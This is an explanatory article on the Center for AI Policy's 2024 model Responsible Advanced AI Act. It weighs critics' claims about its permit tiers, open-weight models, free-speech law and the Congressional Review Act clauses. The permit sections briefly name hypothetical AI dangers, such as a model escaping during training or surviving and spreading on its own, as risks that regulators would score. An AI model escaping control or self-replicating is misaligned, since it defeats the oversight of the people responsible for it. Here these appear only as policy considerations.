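# Critics' treatment of the Center for AI Policy's model Responsible Advanced AI Act

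## The 2024 model act, its authors and its critics

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) is a draft US federal law on advanced AI. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, wrote it and released it on 9 April 2024. Under the draft, a new federal agency would decide whether companies could train and release the most powerful AI systems. Developers would owe damages for some harms even without proof of carelessness. People who defied the agency could go to prison, and the government could halt AI work in an emergency.

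No member of Congress took up the draft, but libertarian and free-market writers paid attention to it, and some cited it as proof of what people who worry about AI want from government. CAIP replied that the best-known of these attacks misdescribed the text. Much of the dispute is about what the clauses provide, and the rest is about how much one small group's draft can show about the aims of a whole movement. CAIP rewrote its proposal in April 2025, so calling the original "the 2024 model act" avoids confusion.

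### Model bills and introduced bills

A model bill is a complete draft law that an outside group writes for legislators to copy, adapt or debate. Anyone can write one, but it has no legal force and Congress need not act on it.

An introduced bill has a sponsor in Congress, a number and a committee assignment. The first page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a later proposal for federal oversight of AI, names Representative Jay Obernolte as the person introducing it and has a line for a member's signature and blanks for the number and committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), an entry in a database of legislation, shows that Obernolte's bill became number 9925 on 23 July 2026 and was before two House committees.

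Members of Congress can also release a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released one nicknamed the Great American AI Act, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Even a discussion draft has politicians' names on it, while the 2024 model act had only CAIP's.

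Opponents of AI regulation also write model bills. One bill they opposed was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most capable AI systems. Critics often discussed it together with the 2024 model act. The newsletter post *Making SB 1047 Illegal* announced a draft federal law that would override such state measures. Its writer had produced the draft with two others, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, and explained that their side of the debate published far more evidence than policy. Ball wrote his own draft statute in 2025.

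### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP introduced itself on 28 August 2023 in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* (Larsen 2023), a post that was also a job advertisement. Larsen wrote that the new organisation would try to influence US policy to reduce "existential and catastrophic risks" from AI, meaning human extinction and disasters somewhat short of it. Its immediate aim was to give the US government the capacity to press a "stop button for AI". Larsen added that CAIP had already proposed legislation that would set up a federal authority to monitor hardware and license advanced systems, and impose strict liability (legal responsibility for harm without proof of negligence) for extreme harms. So the main outlines of the 2024 model act existed more than seven months before its public release.

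Thomas Larsen, a former technical researcher on AI safety, ran the group at that point, and Jason Green-Lowe was its legislative director. By April 2024 Green-Lowe was executive director and spoke for the act in public. His staff biography, the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe*, lists a Harvard law degree and more than a decade of work as a product safety litigator and compliance adviser to nonprofits.

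It is less clear who drafted the text. CAIP published it under the organisation's name and credited no individual in the announcement. Green-Lowe's job as legislative director makes him an obvious candidate, but a job title is weak evidence of authorship. There is slightly better evidence that Larsen helped write the earlier draft, because he referred to "our threshold" when explaining how capable a model had to be before it needed a licence. He wrote that CAIP had set the threshold just above Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download and that scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. He reasoned that regulating weaker models would achieve little, since anybody who wanted one could use Llama 2 instead. He also accepted that the threshold might have to rise as better free models appeared.

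By its own count, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) never had more than ten full-time employees, and for most of its first year it had five or fewer. On its home page, CAIP attributes most of its money to unnamed individual donors, several of whom grew rich in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It also acknowledges seed funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It declines money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware. CAIP is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby more freely than an ordinary charity.

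Besides promoting its model act, CAIP lobbied for other people's bills, some of them quite mild. In September 2024 the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) listed CAIP, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among the endorsers of a bill to establish a federal centre to research and evaluate AI systems. CAIP has since run out of funding and stopped most of its work, keeping only a network for young AI safety advocates and a free service that reviews draft legislation.

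### From March to April 2024

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) first posted the 2024 model act on 11 March 2024, four weeks before the announcement that drew the critics. On the web page that carried this version, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), CAIP matched the act's text to "Line of Effort 4", one of the numbered strands of work in an action plan by Gladstone AI. Gladstone had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories for the 284-page plan. CAIP praised the plan but added that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in it.

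CAIP released the act publicly on 9 April. In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe called the act "a safety net for the digital age" and argued that AI companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risk themselves. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a new web page for the act, repeated much of the March wording but no longer mentioned Gladstone. It also provided a one-page summary and a section-by-section explainer. On both pages, CAIP said it hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of the text and offered to help adapt portions of it.

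Politico Pro, a subscription news service for policy professionals, covered the release and reported that the draft was "so far without any congressional sponsors", as quoted in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

### The act in outline

The 2024 model act would create the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an Administrator whom the President would appoint and the Senate confirm. The agency would classify AI systems as low, medium, high or extremely high concern. For a high-concern system, a developer would need separate permits from the agency for the hardware, the training, possession of the finished model and its deployment to users. The agency would also track high-performance AI chips. People harmed by AI could sue under strict liability, and some violations of the act would be crimes. In an emergency,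 the government could suspend permits and stop AI work altogether. The act would also protect whistleblowers. *RTFB* (Zvi, 2024), a commentary that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz published the day after the act's release, covers all of these provisions. It follows the order of the act's sections and quotes several of them at length.

Developers train an AI model by having computers process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output is good enough. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total number of FLOP in a training run is only a rough measure of the model's scale, because two models can take the same amount of arithmetic and differ in what they can do. The 2024 model act nonetheless used this measure for its starting rule, under which a system with fewer than 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros)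 in its final training run would begin in the low-concern tier.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. The term excludes the many tools people call AI that do a single job, such as forecasting the weather or detecting fraud. One dispute about the act is how far it would reach such tools.

A developer who releases a model with open weights lets anyone download its parameters and run or alter it without the developer's help. Ball's draft statute distinguishes this from open-source release, in which the developer also publishes the code and training data under a recognised open licence. People arguing over the 2024 model act mostly write "open source" for both. For most of the objections, the weights are what matters, because anyone who has them can run the model and the developer cannot take them back.

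Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources. It became known for practical charity, such as paying for bed nets against malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, and some of its donors later funded work on the risks of AI. Critics describe this history as a decline. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* makes the accusation in its title. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, wrote the piece and lists it among the newsletter's articles. The movement's most notorious donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had by then been convicted of fraud, which hurt its reputation in Washington.

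### The people who commented

The first reactions were short and came almost at once. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", the legal term for a government ban on expression before it happens. Neil Chilson posted on X that it was the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. His author page at the libertarian magazine *Reason* lists him as head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator. Matt Mittelsteadt objected to the severability clause, which governs what remains of a law if a court strikes down the rest. Jeremiah Johnson thought the bill was so incompetent that it would damage the cause of regulating AI.

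All four comments appear in *RTFB*, which Zvi published on 10 April 2024, so they were made by that date. He gives no affiliation for Mittelsteadt or Johnson, and he only paraphrases Johnson's view.

Mowshowitz is not a neutral compiler, because he thinks advanced AI may be catastrophically dangerous and supports much of what the act sets out to do. He also complained that Duffield was one of those who "cry wolf all the time". However, he read far more of the text than the others showed signs of having read, and he criticised it as he went, sometimes sharply. He skipped sections that he took for standard boilerplate, and at first he relied on Google's chatbot Gemini for the sections on how the agency would make rules. He went back to one of those sections because of Chilson's post and examined it line by line.

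Zvi also asked an unnamed political professional who did not work on AI to read the act without first hearing Zvi's opinion. This reader thought it was well drafted but would have given the new powers to an existing agency. Zvi's public request on Twitter brought one more volunteer, Jules Robins, who welcomed the act as a starting point and worried at least as much about checks that might hold the agency back as about overreach.

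Chilson later expanded his post into an article for Reason, *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, which paired the 2024 model act with SB 1047 and attributed both to a radical faction of effective altruism. It is the most detailed attack on the act by any of the commentators. Chilson wrote that SB 1047 had passed the California Senate, which happened on 21 May 2024, and Green-Lowe answered what he called Chilson's "recent" critique on 8 July, so the article appeared between those dates. Chilson also noted that the federal act still had no congressional sponsor, as Politico Pro had reported in April.

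Green-Lowe (2024) replied briefly in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, disputing Chilson's account of weather forecasting models, open-source projects and the length of the emergency powers, and urging Congress to pass the act quickly. Nine months later CAIP published a rewritten version, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act (the 2025 model act), which relies on private audits. The Center for AI Policy (2025) presented it as a resource for lawmakers and industry.

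| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2024 | CAIP posts a version of the 2024 model act and links it to Gladstone AI's action plan |
| 9 April 2024 | CAIP releases the act to the public; Politico Pro reports that it has no congressional sponsor |
| By 10 April 2024 | Duffield, Chilson, Mittelsteadt and Johnson criticise the act |
| 10 April 2024 | Zvi publishes his clause-by-clause reading |
| Between 21 May and 8 July 2024 | Chilson's article appears in Reason |
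| 8 July 2024 | Green-Lowe replies in a letter to the editor |
| 29 April 2025 | CAIP announces the 2025 model act |

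## Risk tiers, permits and open-source models

The 2024 model act would leave most AI developers alone and closely supervise a few, depending on the concern tier of their systems. The quoted definitions of the low, medium and high tiers come from Zvi's transcription of section 3 of the act. He paraphrased most of the sections on permits and quoted only short phrases from them.

### The four tiers

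A low-concern system has no capabilities "likely to pose major security risks". Systems below the initial threshold of 10^24 FLOP would start in this tier, and Zvi presumes that their developers would not have to do anything.

A medium-concern system has "a small chance of acquiring at least one" dangerous capability. The drafters had in mind a system that turns out somewhat more powerful or harder to control than its developer expected, and so speeds up the development of bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents. Any system at or above 10^24 FLOP would start in this tier unless it met the test for a higher one.

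A system is high-concern if it has at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities are "at or very near the frontier of AI development". The drafters included frontier systems because they reasoned that such systems pose threats "not yet fully understood". A leading laboratory's best new model would therefore normally be high-concern even if nobody had found a specific danger in it.

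The model act left the extremely-high-concern tier for the agency to define within 12 months of passage, with rules for deploying such systems due within 30 months. It listed questions for the agency to consider, including whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether there are mathematical proofs that it is robustly aligned (reliably does what its developers intend), and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate itself, or accelerate science enough to threaten national security. Zvi thought the answer to every question would be no for any system that belonged in the tier, barring some new architecture or method of proof. He concluded that, in practice, nobody would get to build or deploy such a system any time soon. He did not object to that, but the missing definition bothered him because the agency could later set the line much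 too high or much too low. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had left similar gaps in their own safety frameworks.

| Tier | How a system enters it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Presumably nothing |
| Medium concern | 10^24 FLOP or more, if no higher tier applies | Register a training plan and test monthly |
| High concern | A dangerous or frontier-level capability, or a score of 80% on a listed benchmark | Get permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
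| Extremely high concern | Agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules due within 30 months |

The developer of a medium-concern system would register its plan before training. The plan would list the people training the system, the maximum amount of computing, the system's purpose, its final scores on benchmarks chosen by the agency, and the location, including any cloud service. Zvi found it odd to ask for final scores before training began. The drafters may have meant forecasts. During training, the developer would test the system every month. If the system reached 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer would have to report the score and stop training, because the system would now be high-concern.

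### Whether the threshold is too low

Zvi thought the 10^24 threshold should have been higher and named it as one of the places where the act would be too burdensome.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training data. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4×10^23 FLOP, just under the FLOP threshold. This fits Larsen's explanation in 2023 that CAIP had set its earlier licensing threshold just above Llama 2, though he was then talking about capability rather than FLOP. Training a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3×10^24 FLOP, so a developer could cross the FLOP threshold with a mid-sized model and a lot of text.

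AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and proposals, describes a now-defunct Senate bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the figure in the 2024 model act.

The comparison makes the act look harsher than it is. A developer whose training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP would have to register a plan with the agency and test the system monthly, but would need permits only if the system met the criteria for high concern. The paperwork and tests are a modest burden for a company that can afford a training run of that size.

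A bigger problem is that as training methods improve, smaller and cheaper models reach a given benchmark score, so a fixed 80% trigger would catch more and more of them. Under section 8, the Administrator would review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. Zvi pointed out that the agency should also use the review to drop thresholds that were no longer necessary.

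A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a forum copy of Zvi's post, called the rulemaking section a "one-way ratchet" because the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will, but would have to make formal findings before making them easier to get. Chilson made much the same complaint in Reason. If they are right, a threshold set too low at the start would probably stay too low, even though Larsen himself thinks it might have to rise over time.

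### One application from start to finish

If the act were in force, a new model that took 2×10^25 FLOP to train would be at least medium-concern, because that is 20 times the 10^24 FLOP threshold. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about that much compute to train, though a clause sparing existing systems would exempt GPT-4 itself.

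If a company expects its model to match the best systems available, the model is high-concern and the company needs permits before it starts training. If it expects a less capable model, it can register its plan, start training and test each month. If the model then reaches 80% on a listed benchmark, the company must stop training. Its expensive hardware may sit idle while the agency considers an application, so a cautious company would probably apply early.

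A hardware permit covers a specific set of machines, and the company must apply again if it substantially changes or adds to them. The agency scores the application on how well the company checks its customers' identities, secures its systems against hackers and guards the equipment against theft.

A training permit covers one system. The company must describe the greatest capabilities it intends the system to have, explain why they are safe, and give a theory of how capabilities will develop during training. It also needs a plan for what to do if the theory proves wrong, which may mean halting the run altogether and telling the government. The agency also reviews the computing budget and schedule, the safeguards against the model escaping during training, the plan for keeping officials informed, and the means of detecting unauthorised access.

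Adding a feature that was not in the original permit requires a new permit. Zvi could not tell what counts as a feature, so he asked Gemini. Its guess was that even a new button for clearing the chat history might count, while a gain in the model's speed or efficiency would not. Zvi noted that efficiency matters more for safety than a button does. A real applicant would face the same uncertainty about what counts as a feature.

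The company needs permission to possess this particular set of weights. The agency considers how dangerous the weights are and whether the company knows its customers' real identities, can prevent theft, and gives access only to people with the proper permits.

The last permit, for deployment, covers releasing the final version to a specified set of users. A substantial change to the model or its users requires a new application.

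The agency would also score every applicant on general factors, including the applicant's plans for liability insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents, its record of forecasting capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to do what it promises. The agency could make a permit conditional on outside audits, insurance, limits on computing, watermarks on the system's output, or penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into the company's systems. If the agency chose not to require one of the listed precautions, it would have to explain why.

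Three human officials called "AI Judges" would decide each application. The Administrator would appoint the judges, the agency would pick each panel at random, and private technical evaluators would help. The panel would have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions, though the drafters allowed for the agency lacking the capacity to meet that deadline. A company that lost could appeal to a fixed board, which could examine the case afresh, and then to the courts.

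Four applications submitted one after another would take up to 240 days, but the company could presumably submit some of them together. The deployment application concerns the finished model, so the company would have to submit it later, in at least a second round. Two rounds would take up to 120 days, even if every panel met its deadline and approved at the first attempt.

Zvi disliked the random panels. He thought unpredictable decisions would hurt both business and safety, and he saw no good way to handle a resubmission when a different panel might take a different view. He also thought the appeals protected the wrong side. Criminal courts give defendants repeated protections because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person. For dangerous AI, the worse error is a wrongful approval, yet the act gives the company several tries at approval. Zvi would have preferred easier requirements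 with fewer chances to retry.

The problem with this suggestion is that appeals are also the main protection against an unfair official, and the act would give its officials wide discretion. Jules Robins, Zvi's volunteer reader, was happier with the design. He approved that disagreements inside the agency would favour refusal, and that a second official would have legal standing to challenge an Administrator who wasn't careful enough. One forum commenter wanted technical specialists to make the decisions, with judges intervening only to keep the process fair.

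### How much freedom the officials would have

Chilson wrote that companies would need permits "before developing software" and that the agency could attach conditions arbitrarily. Most software would not need a permit, since the requirement applies to high-concern AI systems. His charge about conditions is stronger. Officials could not invent a condition on a whim, because they would have published rubrics to follow and an applicant could challenge them before the appeals board and in court. But the list of possible precautions ends with a catch-all for others, and the act leaves the agency to decide later how many points each factor is worth and what score an applicant needs.

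Zvi, on the other side of the debate, had the same worry. He did not want an official to grant a permit just because an applicant had met seven criteria out of ten. He liked many of the individual criteria, and was impressed that the drafters had included escape during training, but he wanted more of them to be firm requirements. Under the draft, a company could spend heavily on staff and hardware, try to score well on everything, and still not know what would earn it a permit.

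The reputation factor troubled Zvi most. A company could follow every rule and still have no right to a permit, because officials might not feel comfortable with it. He said this could be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit, or to locking out newcomers generally. A new firm has no reputation and no record of forecasting capabilities, so it would start at a disadvantage against OpenAI or Google even if nobody at the agency wished it harm.

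Zvi did not think that removing officials' discretion would solve the problem, because developers can get around precise rules. If the agency must approve everyone who technically complies, the rules have to be strict enough to stop a company that is looking for loopholes, and careful companies have to follow the same strict rules. Letting officials judge who is trustworthy allows lighter rules for most applicants, but it also lets officials reward their friends. Zvi preferred some flexibility but still felt that the act demanded too much trust in the people running it. Robins also thought the scheme would depend on top officials embracing the spirit of the job, though he doubted that anyone could write a framework for such uncertain risks without leaving room for overreach.

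Chilson's other complaint about permits was that the agency could halt research if a permitted model "proves too competent". This is broadly accurate, and the drafters intended it. Developers must state in their training plan what they will do if a model's capabilities exceed the forecast, and a full halt is one of the possibilities. Readers who doubt that AI is dangerous will find this perverse, since developers are usually trying to make more capable models, but those who see an unexpected jump in ability as an early sign of trouble will consider it the most useful part of the permit.

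This discretion has high stakes because going ahead after being refused a permit would be a felony. Duffield called the scheme a prior restraint because it requires permission in advance. Green-Lowe did not address the discretion over permits in his letter to Reason.

### Weather forecasting

Chilson described an agency that would govern "a wide range of AI systems, from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe answered that the act does not broadly regulate benign systems such as weather models and "explicitly exempts them". The rest of his sentence is garbled in the published letter, but he seems to have meant that it does so by limiting oversight to the most advanced and potentially dangerous systems.

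The act does mention weather forecasting. According to Zvi, section 8 lists it among the uses that qualify for a "fast-track" application on a form of less than two pages. The list also includes self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, the search for mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Fast-track applicants would pay no fee. This is much lighter than the full process, but an exempt developer would not have to fill in a form at all.

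Many weather models would not need the fast-track form. A model trained with fewer than 10^24 FLOP would be low-concern, and its developer would have no duties under the act. A model trained with more would be medium-concern, and its developer would have to register a plan and run monthly tests. If the listed benchmarks measured general knowledge or dangerous skills, a program that predicts rainfall would do badly on them and stay in the medium tier. Green-Lowe can also point to the statement of purpose in section 6, which refers to the risks of "advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". The drafters therefore do not seem to have been targeting weather models. But they did think the permit rules might catch some of them, or they would have had no reason to put weather forecasting on the fast-track list.

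Whether "exempts" is a fair shorthand depends on whether officials had to accept the form from anyone whose system was on the list. If they did, the form would work almost like an exemption. If they could refuse it or demand a full application, a weather forecaster would still need the agency's permission. Zvi, who was not arguing against Chilson, also summarised the principle as specialised systems being "exempt".

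Chilson's sentence is defensible only because the agency would have some authority over a large weather model. His phrase paired forecasting with weapons, which wrongly suggested that both would get similar treatment. Green-Lowe was more accurate about the practical burden, but he overstated what the text provides.

Zvi worried that the fast track was too generous. He thought an image generator could do alarming things, and he wanted eligibility to depend on a system's capabilities rather than its developer's stated purpose. He saw the sense in not bothering a company that adapts an existing model to recommend products, as long as others could not abuse the same route. Robins saw a related gap in the tiers, which he feared would miss powerful models intended for a narrow task. A developer with the modest commercial aim of predicting supply and demand could end up training a system with very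 broad abilities, because the best way to make those predictions might be to forecast world events.

### Open-source models

Chilson wrote that open-source projects "must somehow verify and track the identities of all users" and ensure that each user has a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe denied that the act would force all open-source projects to track their users. He said that such projects would pay no application fee and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly, without disadvantaging open approaches.

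Green-Lowe is right about the word "all". An open-source project with a low-concern model would not have to check its users' identities, and the duties Zvi describes for medium-concern systems do not include identity checks either. Chilson did not indicate that the requirements differ by tier.

The charge is much stronger for high-concern systems. One factor in the score for a weights permit is whether the holder knows its customers' real identities, though "must" is too strong for a factor in a score. Zvi was unsure who the customers would be and hoped the term meant companies with a deployment permit rather than every eventual user. On either reading, a project that posts its weights for anyone to download would lose points because it does not know who has them. Chilson put "legitimate, pro-social interest" in quotation marks, but those words do not appear in Zvi's account of the permit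 rules. This is only weak evidence against Chilson, because Zvi was mostly paraphrasing there.

Green-Lowe's two assurances, the fee exemption and the fairness provision, don't address identity checks. The exemption saves a project money but doesn't help it identify its users. The fairness provision is more relevant. It would require the agency to weigh the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development" against the risk that an open system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market", and to assess each system against all the rubrics, with no automatic determinations. That protects open-source applicants from officials who would reject their applications without reading them, but it doesn't change the rubrics, which are the obstacle.

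The deployment rubric shows why. The agency would consider:

- evidence that the system is robustly aligned under plausible conditions;
- a plan for traceability;
- a plan to prevent use, access and reverse engineering in places without adequate AI safety laws;
- a plan to stop later changes, such as fine-tuning (further training on new data) or plug-ins, from making the system riskier;
- a plan to monitor the system and shut it down if necessary;
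- the danger that it could advance AI capabilities itself, or survive and spread on its own;
- the danger of direct catastrophes, for example through bioweapons or hacking.

A developer who has released a model's weights cannot trace the copies, keep them out of particular countries, prevent people from altering them or switch them off. Evidence of alignment also offers little assurance, because users can remove the safe behaviour by fine-tuning. Zvi concluded that open weights would fail five of the eight considerations he counted in the original text. He thought this meant that releasing the weights of a high-concern model "must be illegal", although a developer might still be able to share its source code or data. He had little patience with the fairness provision, which he read as a question about whether a project might be acceptable if it were not really open.

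Zvi supported this result, so he had no motive to exaggerate the act's severity to discredit it, but he claimed more than the text supports. The act contains no outright ban in the sections he describes, forbids automatic refusals, and lets the agency set the passing score. A sympathetic Administrator could give the benefits of openness enough weight to approve a release. One commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, who also found some of the penalties too weak, asked for "a strong stand against dangerous open-weight models", which suggests that the commenter did not think the act already took one.

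Better drafting could not remove the underlying disagreement. Supporters of open weights value the freedom to use and change a model without anyone's permission, and that freedom counts against an applicant under the deployment rubric. Zvi challenged them to propose another way to achieve the act's aims, and said that none had offered him even the start of a plan. He reported that they usually deny the danger exists. If they are right, there is no good reason to require permits for open or closed models. But a developer who finds a problem after releasing the weights cannot fix it in other people's copies, which matters if some models are as dangerous as the high-concern tier assumes.

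In his letter, Green-Lowe therefore corrects Chilson on how many projects the act would affect, but does not answer him about the most capable ones. A group that wanted to release a high-concern model openly would not have to pay the application fee and would get a hearing, but it would then be scored on several things it could not do.

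## Free speech, Congress and the courts

Duffield called the permit system an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Chilson complained that the drafters had tried to bypass Congress and the courts. In the statement Zvi quoted, Duffield gave no legal argument, and Zvi gave none in reply. Zvi did write that he wanted critics who could distinguish between a bill that judges would laugh at and one of merely doubtful legality, preferably with probabilities.

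### Prior restraint

US courts presume that prior restraints, which ban speech before it is published, are unconstitutional because, unlike punishment after publication, they keep the public from hearing the speech at all. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The test associated with that case is whether publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and the government has rarely met it. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on the question.

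Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call such bans classic prior restraints and distinguish them from administrative prior restraints, which require a speaker to get a licence. Both work for AI safety organisations and favour licensing, so they are sympathetic sources. Their conclusions depend on how a licensing scheme is designed, but they analyse licensing in general rather than the 2024 model act.

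A licensing scheme for speech can be lawful if it has certain safeguards. The Supreme Court developed these in cases such as *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board whose approval cinemas needed before showing a film. Mark and Scher list four such safeguards.

| Safeguard | The 2024 model act |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval and refusal | Published rubrics, but the agency would later choose the points and the passing score |
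| A prompt decision | 60 days, with allowance for an agency that lacks the capacity |
| Review by a court | An appeal to a board, then to the courts |
| Government must justify a refusal | The applicant must earn a high enough score |

The act does well on court review, tolerably on speed and badly on the other two criteria. Mark and Scher are confident about licensing partly because they assume that officials would apply clear standards, but the act leaves most of the standards for later. The Supreme Court has warned that giving a licensing official "unbridled discretion" may result in censorship, and the act's scoring factor for an applicant's reputation is open to that objection.

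Courts do not require all these procedures when a scheme is content-neutral, meaning that it regulates the time, place or manner of speech and not its subject. They still expect adequate standards to guide officials. So the vagueness that Chilson and Zvi both criticized on policy grounds is also the act's main weakness under the First Amendment, if the First Amendment applies at all.

### Whether an AI model is speech

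The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech. Mark and Scher consider the parts of a model separately and reach different answers.

Hardware is outside the First Amendment, so the hardware permit raises no speech problem. Training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write, read and discuss them. The leading case concerned Daniel Bernstein, an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program without the required export licence. A district court agreed that his source code was speech. Mark and Scher read the appeals court's decision as declining to extend the same protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads, and add that the decision does not bind other courts.

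Some think model weights resemble object code, because nobody debates a model's parameters one by one and the parameters instruct a computer rather than convey an idea to a person. If courts agree, the permit for possessing weights survives Duffield's objection, and so does much of the burden on open release. An opponent would reply that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its working parts are also its expressive parts. The best plaintiff would probably be a university laboratory that wanted to publish weights for other researchers to study, since Bernstein's academic purpose helped him a good deal.

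Restrictions on a model's outputs are the hardest for the government to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs as the speech of the human user, much as they would protect a pamphlet regardless of what machine printed it. They also expect protection because listeners have a right to receive speech. The model itself would not have rights. On this view, the deployment permit restricts a tool that people use to speak, and a court would have to decide how strictly to review it.

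If the court found the restriction content-neutral, the government would have to show that it was substantially related to an important interest. Courts have upheld much software regulation on that basis, including limits on programs used to break copy protection and make untraceable guns. In January 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or shut it down in the United States. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and accepted the national security reason for it.

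But a rule that a model must not explain how to make a bioweapon looks like a rule about content. If courts treated it as one, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn restriction, which is a much harder test. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. They concede that some judges may find the danger of losing control of an AI system too abstract, and think biological weapons make the stronger case. The 2024 model act relied on both dangers.

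"Abjectly unconstitutional" is therefore too strong. Under existing precedent, the government would have a decent chance of defending the rules on hardware and weights, but would face a serious challenge to those on deployment. Duffield would have had a stronger argument if he had attacked the discretion the Act gives officials, because a court could strike down the licensing scheme on that ground even if it accepted the idea of licensing.

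### Rules that take effect at once

Chilson's post on X pointed to section 6 of the act, on how the agency would make rules. Several of the section's clauses concern the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. A major rule, roughly one with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more, normally cannot take effect for 60 days. Congress can cancel a rule by joint resolution if the President signs it or two-thirds of each house override a veto. In *The Return of the Congressional Review Act*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Larkin (2024) praises the law as a fast way to nullify bad rules and credits Congress and the first Trump administration with proving its value.

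The first disputed clause would let the Administrator skip the 60-day wait by finding this necessary "to reduce or contain a major security risk" and notifying Congress in writing. Congress could still cancel the rule afterwards, because the act expressly preserves the effect of a resolution of disapproval. Chilson was therefore wrong, at least about this clause, to write in Reason that the act attempts to "exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act".

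The clause also has a precedent in the 1996 law, which already allows the President to waive the wait by executive order for reasons that include national security and an imminent threat to health or safety. PolicyRisk, a guide to the law, lists another exception, which applies if an agency certifies that delaying a rule would be impractical, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The drafters copied the President's power and gave it to the Administrator, so the new element is that the head of one agency could make a national security judgement that otherwise belongs to the President.

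Zvi defended the clause as a reasonable way to stop dangerous activity first and argue about it later. He also thought a court could review the Administrator's finding of a major security risk, but this is doubtful. PolicyRisk lists a provision that bars courts from reviewing actions under the Congressional Review Act, the law the Administrator would be acting under. Larkin wants Congress to let private parties sue when an agency fails to submit a rule, which suggests they can't easily do so now. A company could still challenge the rule itself, but probably not the decision to speed it up.

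By itself, waiving the 60-day wait would save the Administrator two months out of perhaps ten. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, then 30 to 60 days of public comment, then a second review of up to 90 days. These steps can take up to 240 days before the 60-day wait begins, not counting drafting time. In a real emergency, the agency would need the existing "good cause" exception to public comment or the act's separate emergency powers.

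### The 20% clause

When Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless a later law allows it. The 1996 law does not define the phrase. An agency that guesses wrong wastes its work, so the uncertainty discourages agencies from reissuing a rule with only small changes.

The model act replaces the uncertainty with a numerical test, under which a new rule would not be substantially the same if it changed "at least one material threshold or material consequence by at least 20%".

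Suppose the agency requires an outside audit for any training run above 10^25 FLOP, with a fine of $10 million for skipping it. Congress decides that the audits are a waste of money and cancels the rule. The agency then reissues it with a threshold of 1.2×10^25 FLOP and changes nothing else. A company planning a run of 2×10^25 FLOP would need the same audit and risk the same fine as under the rule that Congress rejected. Only runs between the two thresholds would become exempt. If the computing used in leading training runs grew fourfold a year, a company that kept pace from just under the old threshold would pass the new one in about seven weeks.

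The agency could also replace the rejected rule with a harsher one, keeping the original threshold but raising the fine to $12 million. If Congress cancelled that too, the agency could raise the fine to $14.4 million. Each cancellation would need a majority in both houses and the signature of the President who appointed the Administrator, or enough votes to override a veto. The Administrator could also waive the 60-day wait each time.

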